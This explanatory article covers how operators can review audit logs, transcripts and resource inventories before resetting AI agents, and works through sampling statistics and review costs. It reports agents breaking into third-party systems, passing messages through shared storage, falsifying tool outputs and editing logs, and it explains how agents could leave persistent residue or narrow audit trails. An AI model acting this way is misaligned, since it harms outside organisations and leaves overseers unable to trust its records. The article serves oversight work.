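# Reviewing audit logs before an AI agent is reset: cost, sampling, inventory comparison and automated triage

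## What survives an agent's reset and which records show it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools. It runs commands, edits files and sends requests to cloud services, reading each result before choosing the next step. It builds up a context (its instructions, its reasoning so far and the outputs of its tools) and usually a directory of working files. A reset ends that instance and starts a new one without the memory, context or working files. Operators reset agents when a task ends or a context grows unwieldy. Some also do it as a precaution, since a new instance starts without any bad plans or planted instructions the old one had.

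Commercial platforms routinely reset agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts customers' agents in AgentCore Runtime, which gives each user session its own small virtual machine. When a session ends, AWS terminates the machine and sanitizes its memory, according to its *Use isolated sessions for agents*. AWS explains elsewhere in its documentation that a session ends after 15 minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total, and that a later request with the same session identifier gets a new environment. Developers who want to keep context have to store it in a separate memory service. So even a thorough reset clears only the machine the agent ran on and doesn't affect whatever the agent reached from there.

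Suppose a company asks an agent to set up a nightly export of its sales figures. The agent creates an access key for the export program to log in with, a scheduled job in the company's cloud account that starts the program at 2 a.m., and a storage bucket (a named container for files) to hold the output. The operator then resets the agent, which erases its context and the drafts in its working directory. The key, the job and the bucket remain because they belong to the cloud account.

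Residue is anything the agent created or changed that survives the reset, such as a key, an account, a scheduled job, a server, a stored message, or a loosened permission on something that already existed. Most residue is presumably harmless, and much of it, like a requested export, is the intended result of the work. The problem is residue that nobody approved or that nobody knows about.

### What residue can do

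A scheduled job keeps running after the agent that installed it exits. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a single Linux machine. An agent acting on an attacker's request installed an hourly job and a script for it to run. After the agent exited, the operating system's scheduler started the script, which opened a network connection for the attacker. The scheduler was not one of the agent's processes, so ending the agent did not stop it.

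After a reset, an access key still works for anyone who holds a copy, including the agent's next instance, until somebody revokes it. The engineering blog post *Credentials Residue*, on tianpan.co, gives an illustrative example in which a security audit finds that a retired meeting-summary agent still has read access to the company's documents six months after the product ended. The post distinguishes revoking a token, which ends one active login, from removing the identity behind it, along with its credentials and any access it has delegated. The blogger thinks teams often only revoke the token.

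The bucket can carry information to the next instance. In a separate test by Bao and colleagues, one session wrote an instruction into a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later, independent session followed it when a user made an ordinary request. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a similar but much larger case outside the laboratory in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through shared storage. One agent handed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Many of these agents were running at the same time, so the incident doesn't strictly show information surviving a reset. But a message in shared storage doesn't depend on its sender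 still running, so the same channel would work across a reset.

### The transcript

The transcript is the agent's own record of the messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs in a run. The software framework around the model usually writes it. The transcript is the best place to look for intent because it contains the request and the reasoning that led to each action.

The transcript's coverage of effects is much weaker. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can evade tools that log at this level. If the agent runs a script, the transcript may contain one successful "execute script" call, whatever the script went on to do. The transcript also ends when the run ends. In the scheduled-job test above, it could have shown the agent installing the job, but not the job running an hour later.

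An agent may also be able to falsify parts of its transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on the METR investigation and reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the dataset contained false tool outputs. Agents had produced these by appearing to run one command while running another. All the examples the investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests. The agents also edited some action logs they could access, but the transcripts did not come from those logs, and the investigators did not see any agent successfully edit the transcripts' source. This was one unusual incident, in which the agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so the 7% figure can't be applied to ordinary work. The incident does show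 that a reviewer can't treat a transcript as independent evidence about the agent that produced it.

### The audit log

The system an agent acts on keeps the audit log. For the sales-export agent, that system is the cloud provider, which writes an entry when it receives a request to create a key, whether the request came from a tool call, a script or a script started by another script. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes the purpose of these logs as answering "who did what, where, and when?"

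That list doesn't include why the agent acted. Zheng and colleagues write that, to a monitor without the agent's instructions, an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same as a compromised agent writing a malicious one. The log records which account made a request, so two instances that share an account may be hard to tell apart. Recovering the sequence of events also takes some work, because entries in CloudTrail log files appear in no specific order, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*.

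The larger gap concerns which actions produce an entry at all. Providers separate changes to the configuration of resources from operations on the data inside them. Google Cloud sorts its entries into four types:

- Admin Activity entries record changes to the configuration or metadata of resources, such as a new virtual machine or a changed permission. Google always writes them, and customers cannot turn them off.
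- System Event entries record configuration changes that Google's own systems make, for example when a group of servers grows automatically. These are always on too.
- Policy Denied entries record requests that Google refused for breaking a security policy. Customers can't disable them, but can filter them out of storage.
- Data Access entries record reads of configuration, and any creating, changing or reading of the data that users keep in a resource. They are off by default, except for the BigQuery data warehouse, because they can be very large.

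AWS makes much the same distinction. Its CloudTrail log captures "management events" by default. AWS's *WKLD.07* describes these as events that create, modify or delete resources. Reads and writes of individual files in a bucket are "data events". Customers have to turn on logging of data events for each type of resource and pay extra for it, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

By default, the log omits data operations, which include writing files to a bucket as well as reading them, so the common summary "reads aren't logged" understates the problem. The log records the creation of the sales-export bucket but not a note that the agent leaves there for its successor. If the agent puts the note in an existing, approved bucket, it produces no log entry at all.

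Smaller gaps remain even with all logging switched on. Google writes no audit logs for resources that anyone can use without logging in. If an agent opened a bucket to the public, the logs would show the permission change but not the downloads that followed.

The agent is not meant to be able to alter this record, but whether it can depends on its permissions. Customers cannot control Google's Admin Activity log, so presumably their agents cannot either. On AWS, a customer sets up a "trail" to collect events, and AWS's *Logging management events* shows that whoever edits the trail can limit it to reads or to writes, or leave out events from the service that manages encryption keys. An agent with administrator rights over logging could therefore narrow the record of its own later actions without forging any entries.

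### The inventory

An inventory is a list of the resources that exist at a given moment. The operator's own tools produce it, normally by querying each cloud service for everything it currently holds. The list is short because it needs no history, and it also includes leftover resources created before the logs begin.

An inventory lists a key but not the reason for it, and often not the person or agent that created it. It also omits anything the agent created and then deleted, and anything in a system that nobody thought to query. Agents can leave resources in many systems, and a post on tianpan.co lists logins with outside vendors, roles in data warehouses, tool registries, saved datasets and dashboards. Agents create many of these while running, so they never appear in the deployment files that engineers would normally consult. The post recommends tagging every resource with an agent identifier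 when it is created. This would help engineers who forget what an honest agent created, but it would help less with an agent that leaves the tag off.

An agent with enough access can change the inventory by changing the resources themselves, or give an unapproved resource a name that looks routine. Google Cloud's informal guidance on suspicious activity around AI resources advises customers to identify unfamiliar resources, including service accounts and agent identities, and to delete those that unauthorised accounts created. Customers need a list of approved resources to tell which ones are unfamiliar.

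The table applies these points to what the sales-export agent did and to three other actions it might have taken. Its entries are based on the assumptions of default logging, an unaltered transcript and an inventory that covers cloud resources but not their contents.

| Action | In the transcript | In the cloud audit log | In the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the access key | The tool call | The creation | The key |
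| Creates the scheduled job in the cloud account | The tool call, but no later runs | The creation | The job |
| Creates the bucket | The tool call | The creation | The bucket |
| Writes a note into the bucket | The tool call | Nothing | The bucket, but not the note |
| Runs a script that makes a second key | Possibly only the command that started the script | The creation of the second key | Both keys |
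| Adds a scheduled task inside a long-lived server | The command | Nothing | The server, but not the task |

The last row is easy to overlook. When the agent adds a task to a server's own scheduler, it changes a file on that server but sends no request that the cloud provider could log. Detecting the change requires a record from the server's operating system.

Researchers have built two tools to link such system records to the agent's reasoning. AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, captures both the model's traffic and the machine's activity, then links them by process ancestry, matching text and closeness in time, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. It cannot link a job that runs an hour later under a different parent process. AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, instead labels each file the agent writes, and any process that later opens the file picks up the label. It traced both of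 their case studies back to the model interaction that began them, and it slowed the agent's work by at most 8%. The result is promising, but two case studies are limited evidence, and Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or go missing. Neither tool's tests covered residue in a cloud account.

### The question a review has to answer

A review before a reset has to determine whether anything unapproved remains in the systems the agent could reach. Reviewers can easily confuse this with asking how often the agent misbehaves or exactly what happened, but those questions call for different evidence.

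Suppose the sales-export agent made a second key at noon, used it to copy the customer database to somewhere outside the company, and deleted the key at one o'clock. This is a serious incident, but it leaves nothing unapproved in the company's systems. If the agent instead made a temporary key for a legitimate test and never removed it, few people would call that misbehaviour, but an unapproved key remains and somebody should delete it.

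The rate at which an agent misbehaves over many runs helps an operator decide whether to keep using it, but a low rate doesn't show that any particular reset is safe. Working out exactly what happened means reconstructing the agent's actions and the reasons for them, which can take more time and money than any operator will spend at every reset. For the July incident, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, mostly to study one week of activity. METR acknowledges that the volume of material still forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

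Unapproved residue can come from carelessness, an attacker's instructions or an agent acting on its own account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down, though METR expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months. The assessment drew on model evaluations, company disclosures, a red-teaming exercise and published work. It concerns what agents could do and does not measure how much residue they leave.

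### A running example

The work needed to answer the question depends on volume. In a hypothetical firm that resets agents 200 times a day, each agent has generated 20,000 audit-log events and changed 30 resources, counting new ones, before its reset. These illustrative figures come to 4 million log events and 6,000 changed resources a day, or about 670 events for every changed resource. The sales-export agent accounts for one of the 200 resets, and its key, job and bucket are three of its 30 changed resources.

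## Full review: examining every record

The most direct way for the firm in the running example to look for residue is to examine everything, meaning all 20,000 log events before each of its 200 daily resets. This approach doesn't depend on a theory about where a problem is likely to be. But people use the word "full" for three different things:

- Full collection means that the operator holds a record of every relevant action.
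- Full machine reading means that software has processed every record.
- Full human reading means that a person has looked at every record.

A review can be full in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a person reads all 20,000 events that the cloud provider logged for the sales-export agent. The human reading is full, but the default log omits the note that the agent left in the bucket, so the reader misses it. If the firm instead turns on every kind of logging, runs a filter over the result and has staff look at the 15 events the filter picks out, collection and machine reading are both full, but nobody has looked at the other events.

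Software that reads every record can vary widely in how thoroughly it examines them. A simple filter might only search each line for the words "create key", while a language model might read the whole log and compare it with the agent's task. An operator could truthfully say in both cases that software checked every event, so the claim means little unless the operator also says what the software was checking for.

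All three senses also depend on the period under review. If an earlier instance created an unapproved key last month and nothing has used it since, the records reviewed before today's reset may contain no trace of it, even though the key still works.

### OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes

OpenAI's search through its own agents' past activity is the largest review of this kind with published figures. It followed the July 2026 incident that METR investigated, in which the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to know what else its agents had done before anyone was checking. It posts its findings on a page that it updates by month, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, where it calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind it has identified from its models.

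The Guardian reported on 3 October that OpenAI has to review 50 petabytes of data, or about 50 million gigabytes, and is spending more than $500,000 a day on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). Antipov's *50 петабайт улик* ("50 petabytes of evidence", 2026), an article for a Russian security news site, describes the process. Models first search for episodes in which agents changed the content of websites, got around access controls, or used passwords, API keys (which let programs log in to a service) and other sensitive data. Several successive AI checks narrow the selection, and employees then study each remaining case. One case takes them between 45 minutes and several days, because they have to match the logs against what the model did and what access it had.

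OpenAI started its review of the archive from the Hugging Face incident and is working backward month by month, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, a company spokesperson said OpenAI was prioritising by the type and severity of the impact on third parties. This order is reasonable for an investigation, but it leaves the oldest and least dramatic activity until last, and a forgotten key would probably count as undramatic.

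By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. The company says that a notification doesn't mean anyone's system was compromised, and that it leans towards notifying when an agent's activity exposes a possible weakness, even if the information may have been public all along. Some cases were serious. In June an agent looking for statistics on drug spending got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare portal and reached non-public files, as Antipov recounts. Another case in June involved a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered that one on 29 September, about three months after the access, and told the state government after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny. After roughly a month the review had found no second intrusion on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI expected to find more cases.

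OpenAI says that if the 50 petabytes of records were all plain English text, one person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 66 million years to read them. That reader would get through about 126 million words a year, or 8.3 quadrillion in 66 million years. Dividing 50 petabytes by 8.3 quadrillion words gives six bytes per word, or five letters and a space, so the estimate is sound for plain text. Real archives also contain images, program files and a lot of repetition, so the actual amount of reading is presumably smaller.

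The hardware figure is less well supported. Antipov, who links to OpenAI's page, reports that the review uses about 7,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 accelerators, chips for running large models. The Guardian's figures, as Bot Mutiny relays them, include the daily cost but not the number of chips. If 7,000 is right, the chips supply 168,000 chip-hours a day, and the daily cost of $500,000 comes to about $3 per chip-hour. A few dollars an hour is an ordinary price for chips of this class, so the daily cost is probably almost all compute, with the employees' time as an additional expense.

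A rough calculation suggests that no model has read all 50 petabytes. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million words, which would be cheap for a capable language model, reading 8.3 quadrillion words would cost about $830 million. At $500,000 a day, OpenAI would take around four and a half years to spend that. The estimate could be off by a lot, since much of the archive may not be text and OpenAI plans to add computing power. Still, the early stages probably discard most of the material by cheaper methods, such as skipping duplicates or searching for particular kinds of request. The published accounts don't give a miss rate for any stage.

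So the review may collect every record that OpenAI kept. Whether machines read every record depends on how much the low-compute early stages count as reading. People clearly don't read every record, and at this scale they couldn't. The records are OpenAI's own records of its agents' activity, presumably a mixture of transcripts and internal logs, unlike the ones a firm would check for residue in its cloud account. The outside websites keep their own logs of what happened to them.

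Those totals are interim figures from late September and early October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described changes to the company's practice. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These measures should leave less for a future review to find, but they don't show how much the search of the old records has missed.

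An ordinary firm has a much smaller problem. If each log event in the running example takes up 1,500 bytes, a day's 4 million events come to 6 gigabytes, or about a billion words by the same conversion. At 10 cents per million words, a model could read all of them for about $100 a day. The real price might be several times higher, because log entries are full of long identifiers that models process less efficiently than prose. The firm could still afford to have a model read every event, but doing the same work by hand would occupy hundreds of people even at two seconds per event.

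### Why people who read everything miss rare items

Suppose the firm hired those people anyway. They would still miss things, and the best-known evidence for this comes from research on how people search images. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the standard experiment in 2005 as *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked at artificial images of baggage, cluttered with overlapping, semi-transparent objects, and reported whether each image contained a tool. The researchers varied how often a tool was present:

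| Share of images containing a tool | Share of those tools that volunteers missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The task was the same throughout, and the volunteers could look at each image for as long as they liked. Making the tools rarer alone roughly quadrupled the miss rate, a result that later researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Other laboratories have found it too, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites studies in which untrained observers missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in 10% of images or fewer.

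The usual explanation is that people stop looking too soon. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless images in a row learns that "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, and starts giving it after inspecting less of each image. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low quitting threshold, which produces fast responses and many misses. Part of the effect may also come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances observers get used to pressing the "absent" button and do so before they have finished deciding. Letting log reviewers go back and correct hasty answers should reduce the errors that come from habit, but not those that come from ending the search too soon.

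Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible, and describes the effect as stubborn and difficult to mitigate. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one change improved the detection of rare targets. The researchers interrupted long runs in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and observers learned whether each answer was right, but this also raised the number of false alarms. A firm could copy the method by planting harmless test residue in its logs and telling reviewers which items they missed, though it would have to accept more false alarms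 and keep careful track of what it had planted.

Older research on sustained attention used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, such as a blip on a screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening instead involves complex images that stay in view until the expert moves on. Log review is quite similar in this respect, because entries stay in view and the reviewer decides when to stop. A reviewer who has found nothing in 15,000 entries has a strong incentive to skim the last 5,000.

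Residue may also be much rarer than anything in the experiment. If one event in 20,000 is harmful, the rate is 0.005%, which is 200 times lower than the rarest condition that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested. The trend suggests more misses at lower rates, but it does not support an exact estimate.

Other differences favour the log reviewer. Text is searchable, so a reviewer can sort entries by type and pull up every key creation in a few seconds, which the volunteers couldn't do with overlapping shapes. Sorting also raises the prevalence of unapproved entries in the list being reviewed. If one of ten key creations is unapproved, it makes up 10% of that list. But a reviewer who examines only that list is no longer doing a full review.

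Logs are also harder to review because they don't record the reason for an action. The volunteers knew what a tool looked like, but a reviewer may read the entry for an unapproved key and not recognise the problem.

OpenAI's staff made this sort of error twice before the July attack, underestimating relevant evidence they had already seen. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another internal team had noticed an agent using the board and had also seen agents access the internet without permission.

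The same incident shows that a partial clean-up can achieve little. The board was in Artifactory, a store for software packages. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the company had rebuilt the store, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access by 8 July. The timeline also records, under the same date, that agents regained internet access through the store and that one of them created new message directories there with requests that needed no login, which revoking credentials couldn't stop.

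 A reviewer who has opened every entry can therefore report finding no unapproved residue, but not that none exists.

### What security rules require

Security standards don't require people to read everything. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to companies that handle card payments, requires them to review certain logs at least once a day. WithPCI's *10.4.1 The following audit logs are reviewed at least once daily*, an unofficial copy of the requirement in the current version, 4.0.1, lists all security events and the logs of any system that handles card data, any critical system, and any system with a security function, such as a login server. Companies may review logs from other systems periodically, at a frequency they justify with a risk analysis.

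A companion requirement, 10.4.1.1, was a recommendation until 31 March 2025, and since then companies have had to use automated mechanisms for their log reviews. According to WithPCI's copy of the standard, manual review is difficult even for one or two systems because they produce so much data, and software should identify the events that need review. A company can therefore comply in full while its staff look at only a small share of the log.

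A daily review may also come too late, after an agent has been reset. The firm in the running example resets an agent about every seven minutes on average. If PCI DSS applied to its systems, the firm could meet the daily deadline by reviewing its logs every evening, but most of that day's resets would already have happened.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves more to the organisation. Under control AU-6 of its security control catalogue, SP 800-53 Revision 5, the organisation chooses how often to review audit records and what counts as inappropriate or unusual activity. It must report its findings to people it has named, and adjust the level of review when credible information shows that the risk has changed. Under a separate control, AU-2, the organisation also chooses which types of event to log, so it could review every record it holds and still miss an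 important type of event that it never logged.

One optional addition to the control, AU-6(8), comes closer to full review for a narrow class of records. It calls for analysis of the full text of privileged commands, including their parameters. The analysis must run on a physically separate component or a dedicated system so that users with elevated privileges, which would include an agent with administrator rights, can't interfere with it. The parameters also matter for finding residue, since a command's name may show that the agent changed a permission but not that it opened a bucket to the public.

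### Whether reading everything is the safest option

A good argument for full review is that any method that leaves records unopened can miss the one that matters, and an agent that knew which records would go unopened could hide its misconduct in them. Full review can also uncover serious misconduct that left no other trace, such as the theft of the customer database. After a major incident, when nobody knows what else the agents did, a company has good reason to pay for a nearly full review.

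But reading is only one of the steps between harmful residue and its discovery. The residue has to leave a record, the reader has to flag that record, and whoever examines it has to judge it correctly. If *L* is the share of harmful residue that leaves a record, *F* the share of those records that the reading flags, and *J* the share of flagged records that the examiner judges correctly, then

share found = *L* × *F* × *J*.

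With invented values of 80% for *L* and 90% for each of the others, the review finds about 65% of the harmful residue. Perfect flagging would raise this to 72%, and adding perfect judgement would raise it to 80%. If the firm instead left its reading unchanged and improved its logging until *L* reached 95%, the review would find 77%, which is more than with perfect flagging alone. Real values could easily reverse that order, but improving the reading cannot raise the result above *L*.

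The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the card standard, also says in *What is the intent of PCI DSS requirement 10?* (2014) that without effective logging there is no way to determine what happened or what data an intruder accessed. Full review is the most thorough use of existing records, but a firm that relies on it alone has no protection against residue that produced no record, which makes it a poor candidate for the safest option in general.

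Some of the missing evidence is in systems that belong to other people. OpenAI's agents edited comments on outside websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site, to leave data for other agents, according to ITPro, which cites a Reuters report. OpenAI's records might show an agent sending such an edit, but a reviewer would have to check the website to see whether the text is still there. The company also found 53 instances of agents posting users' images to image-hosting sites, under links that the sites didn't list publicly. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI had to work with the hosting providers to take most of the images down, and was still removing the rest in late September.

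## Sampling: what a partial review can establish

The firm in the running example could have its staff read only part of each log, such as 500 of the 20,000 events before a reset (2.5%). What they can conclude depends on how the firm picks the 500 events and on whether it wants to approve this particular reset or learn how its agents behave in general.

In a simple random sample, every event has the same chance of selection. For a stratified sample, the firm sorts the events into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each, often at different rates. It might read half of the events that change permissions and one in a thousand of the routine status checks. Risk-weighted sampling gives each event its own chance of selection, based on a score for how dangerous it looks. The score can come from a simple rule, a statistical model or a language model. In all three methods,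 every event should have some chance of selection, because reviewers can't estimate anything about events they could never have picked.

The firm also has to choose between reading 500 events before each of the day's 200 resets and reading the complete logs of five resets. Either plan covers 100,000 events a day. If the day contains a single bad event, both plans have a 2.5% chance of including it. If one agent instead makes an unapproved key and uses it 19 times, its log contains 20 bad events. Reading 500 events per reset then has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, while reading five complete logs still has a 2.5% chance because all 20 are in the same log. But someone who reads that complete log sees the whole sequence of actions, whereas a single entry for the use of a key may look ordinary on its own.

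### The chance of finding at least one bad event

Let *N* be the number of events in a log, *k* the number of bad ones, and *n* the number that reviewers read at random. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of different sets of *b* items that someone could take from *a* items. Reviewers could draw C(*N*, *n*) different samples, of which C(*N* − *k*, *n*) contain only harmless events. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every bad event, so

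chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

When *k* is small compared with *N*, this is very close to 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. Each bad event has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of going unread, and reviewers find nothing only if all *k* go unread. The table applies the formula to one reset in the running example.

| Bad events among 20,000 | Reading 500 | Reading 2,000 | Reading 10,000 |
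|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 12% | 41% | 97% |
| 20 | 40% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the log contains one bad event, the chance of finding it equals the share of the log that people read. To be 95% sure of finding it, they would have to read 19,000 of the 20,000 events, which saves little. If there are 20 bad events, reading about 2,800 events is enough to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

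This matters for residue because a dangerous item may leave very few entries. If the agent creates a key but never uses it before the reset, the key leaves only one entry, so *k* is 1, the value at which sampling works worst.

The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every bad event they read. If they miss 30% of them, as the volunteers in the baggage experiment did when tools were rarest, the chance of finding a lone event in a sample of 500 falls from 2.5% to 1.75%. No sample size would then give 95% certainty, since even reviewers who read the whole log would find the event only 70% of the time.

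### What it means to find nothing

Most samples will contain nothing bad, so the firm needs to know what it can conclude from a clean one. Suppose a share *p* of all events is bad. The chance that *n* random events are all harmless is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers read 500 events and find nothing bad, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad events is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is about 120 events in a log of 20,000.

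The 120 is an upper limit, not an estimate. The firm may have good reasons to think the real number is zero, but they didn't come from the sample. If reviewers miss 30% of the bad events they read, their 500 events count as only 350 and the limit rises to about 170.

The rule depends on the sample size *n* but not on the total number of events *N*. Reading 500 random events limits the share of bad events to 0.6% whether they come from one reset's log of 20,000 events or from the firm's 4 million events for the day. But up to 120 bad events could remain in the first case and up to 24,000 in the second. A small sample can therefore be good evidence about the rate of bad events in a very large log while leaving thousands of them possible.

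The rule also helps in interpreting an organisation's report that it found nothing. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. How reassuring that is depends on how many runs the scan covered, how METR chose them, and how often the scan would detect an attack.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

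*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one search for rare misconduct in enough detail to compare it with a sample. Anthropic began the search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet, and it used transcripts rather than audit logs.

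It identified three incidents in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did.

- In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
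- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

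Anthropic had identified all three by the day after it started. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The three incidents therefore comprised six runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read a random 1% of the runs, about 1,410, it would have missed all three incidents about 94% of the time. Having found no bad runs in the sample, it could have concluded by the rule of three only that no more than about 300 of all the runs were bad.

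A partial review is much more likely to find one incident than all of them. A random half of the runs would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of the six runs involved in the incidents, but only a 23% chance of including a run from each incident, because two of the three incidents involved only one run each. Finding one might have been enough to justify a wider search. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet, before it had identified all three incidents.

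The July review was incomplete. Anthropic explained in September that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an "agentic search", presumably meaning that AI agents decided where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which staff identified in August while assembling material for METR. In them, staff found a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The missing transcripts were apparently not among the original 141,006, so no random sample of those runs, however large, could have included the fourth incident.

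Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

There were also less severe cases. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports Anthropic's later disclosure that its agents had tried to get into US government websites and had meddled with others. One agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5, had instructions to carry out example tasks on random web pages. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. If reviewers count actions like this as bad, *k* is larger and a sample is more likely to include one. A firm should therefore define a bad event before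 deciding how many records to read.

### Where sampling works well

Anthropic had good reason not to sample when it wanted to find every intrusion, but it did sample when it wanted to know how common a behaviour was. In the September assessment, it estimated how often a model in training justified a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that its environment was simulated. It sampled episodes from different families of tasks, graded them, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family, which is a form of stratified sampling. For one group of computer and website tasks, this was enough to show a fall in Mythos 5's estimated rate, from 0.65% of episodes early in training to 0.14% late in training.

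The firm in the running example could learn about its own agents in the same way. If staff read 100 random events before each reset, they would read 600,000 in 30 days. If they found no bad events in a month, the firm could put an upper limit of about five in a million on the rate, or 600 bad events across 6,000 resets. This wouldn't be enough to clear any single reset, and all 600 could belong to the same one. But the firm could compare one month with the next, or one kind of agent with another.

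Sampling also catches conduct that agents repeat. Suppose the firm reviews a random 10% of resets in full, and something unapproved happens before every reset. The chance that 29 consecutive resets go unreviewed is 0.9^29, or just under 5%, so the firm has a 95% chance of finding the problem within 29 resets. At 200 resets a day, that takes about three and a half hours. If reviewers recognise the problem only 70% of the time, it takes 42 resets, or about five hours. By then the earlier resets will have left residue, but the firm will know what to search for. If the problem occurs before only one reset, the same plan has at best a 10% chance of catching it.

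Perhaps the best use of a random sample is to measure what another check misses. Suppose a filter correctly flags 160 bad events a day across the firm, and over a month staff also read a random sample of 600,000 events that the filter passed. If six of those are bad, the filter is probably letting through about 40 bad events a day, which makes its miss rate 40 out of 200, or 20%. Because this estimate is based on only six events, the data would fit any miss rate from about 8% to 35%. Still, the firm would have no estimate without the sample, because the filter's own output contains no information about the bad events it passed.

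OpenAI could estimate the misses in the early stages of its 50-petabyte search in this way, though the method is weak when misses are extremely rare. Anthropic's first scan passed over about 472 million transcripts. If people read a random 10,000 of these and found no intrusions, up to about 140,000 could still remain. To lower that limit to ten, they would have to read roughly 140 million transcripts.

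### How financial auditors sample

Financial auditors have worked with these limits for decades. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on sampling for auditors of listed companies in the United States, contains an example that matches the rule of three. An auditor is willing to tolerate departures from a company's required procedures in 5% of items, checks 60 items and finds no departures. The auditor may accept the result. Three divided by 60 is 5%, and if 5% of all items were departures, the exact chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be 4.6%.

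The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which accepting some sampling risk isn't justified, such as one so large that an error in it alone could exceed the total error they can tolerate. They sample from the rest, and may first sort those items into similar groups to reduce the sample size. They then scale up the errors in the sample to estimate the total error in the items they sampled from. In the standard's example, $3,000 of overstatement in a sample of 50 items from 1,000 becomes a projected $60,000. Finally, they add the errors they found in the items they examined individually.

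The firm could likewise examine every event that creates a credential, grants access or schedules a job, and sample the reads and status checks. A reset that changes 30 resources might produce 100 such events. Reading all of them would use a fifth of a 500-event budget and raise the chance that the review includes the creation of an unapproved key from 2.5% to 100%, as long as the log records it.

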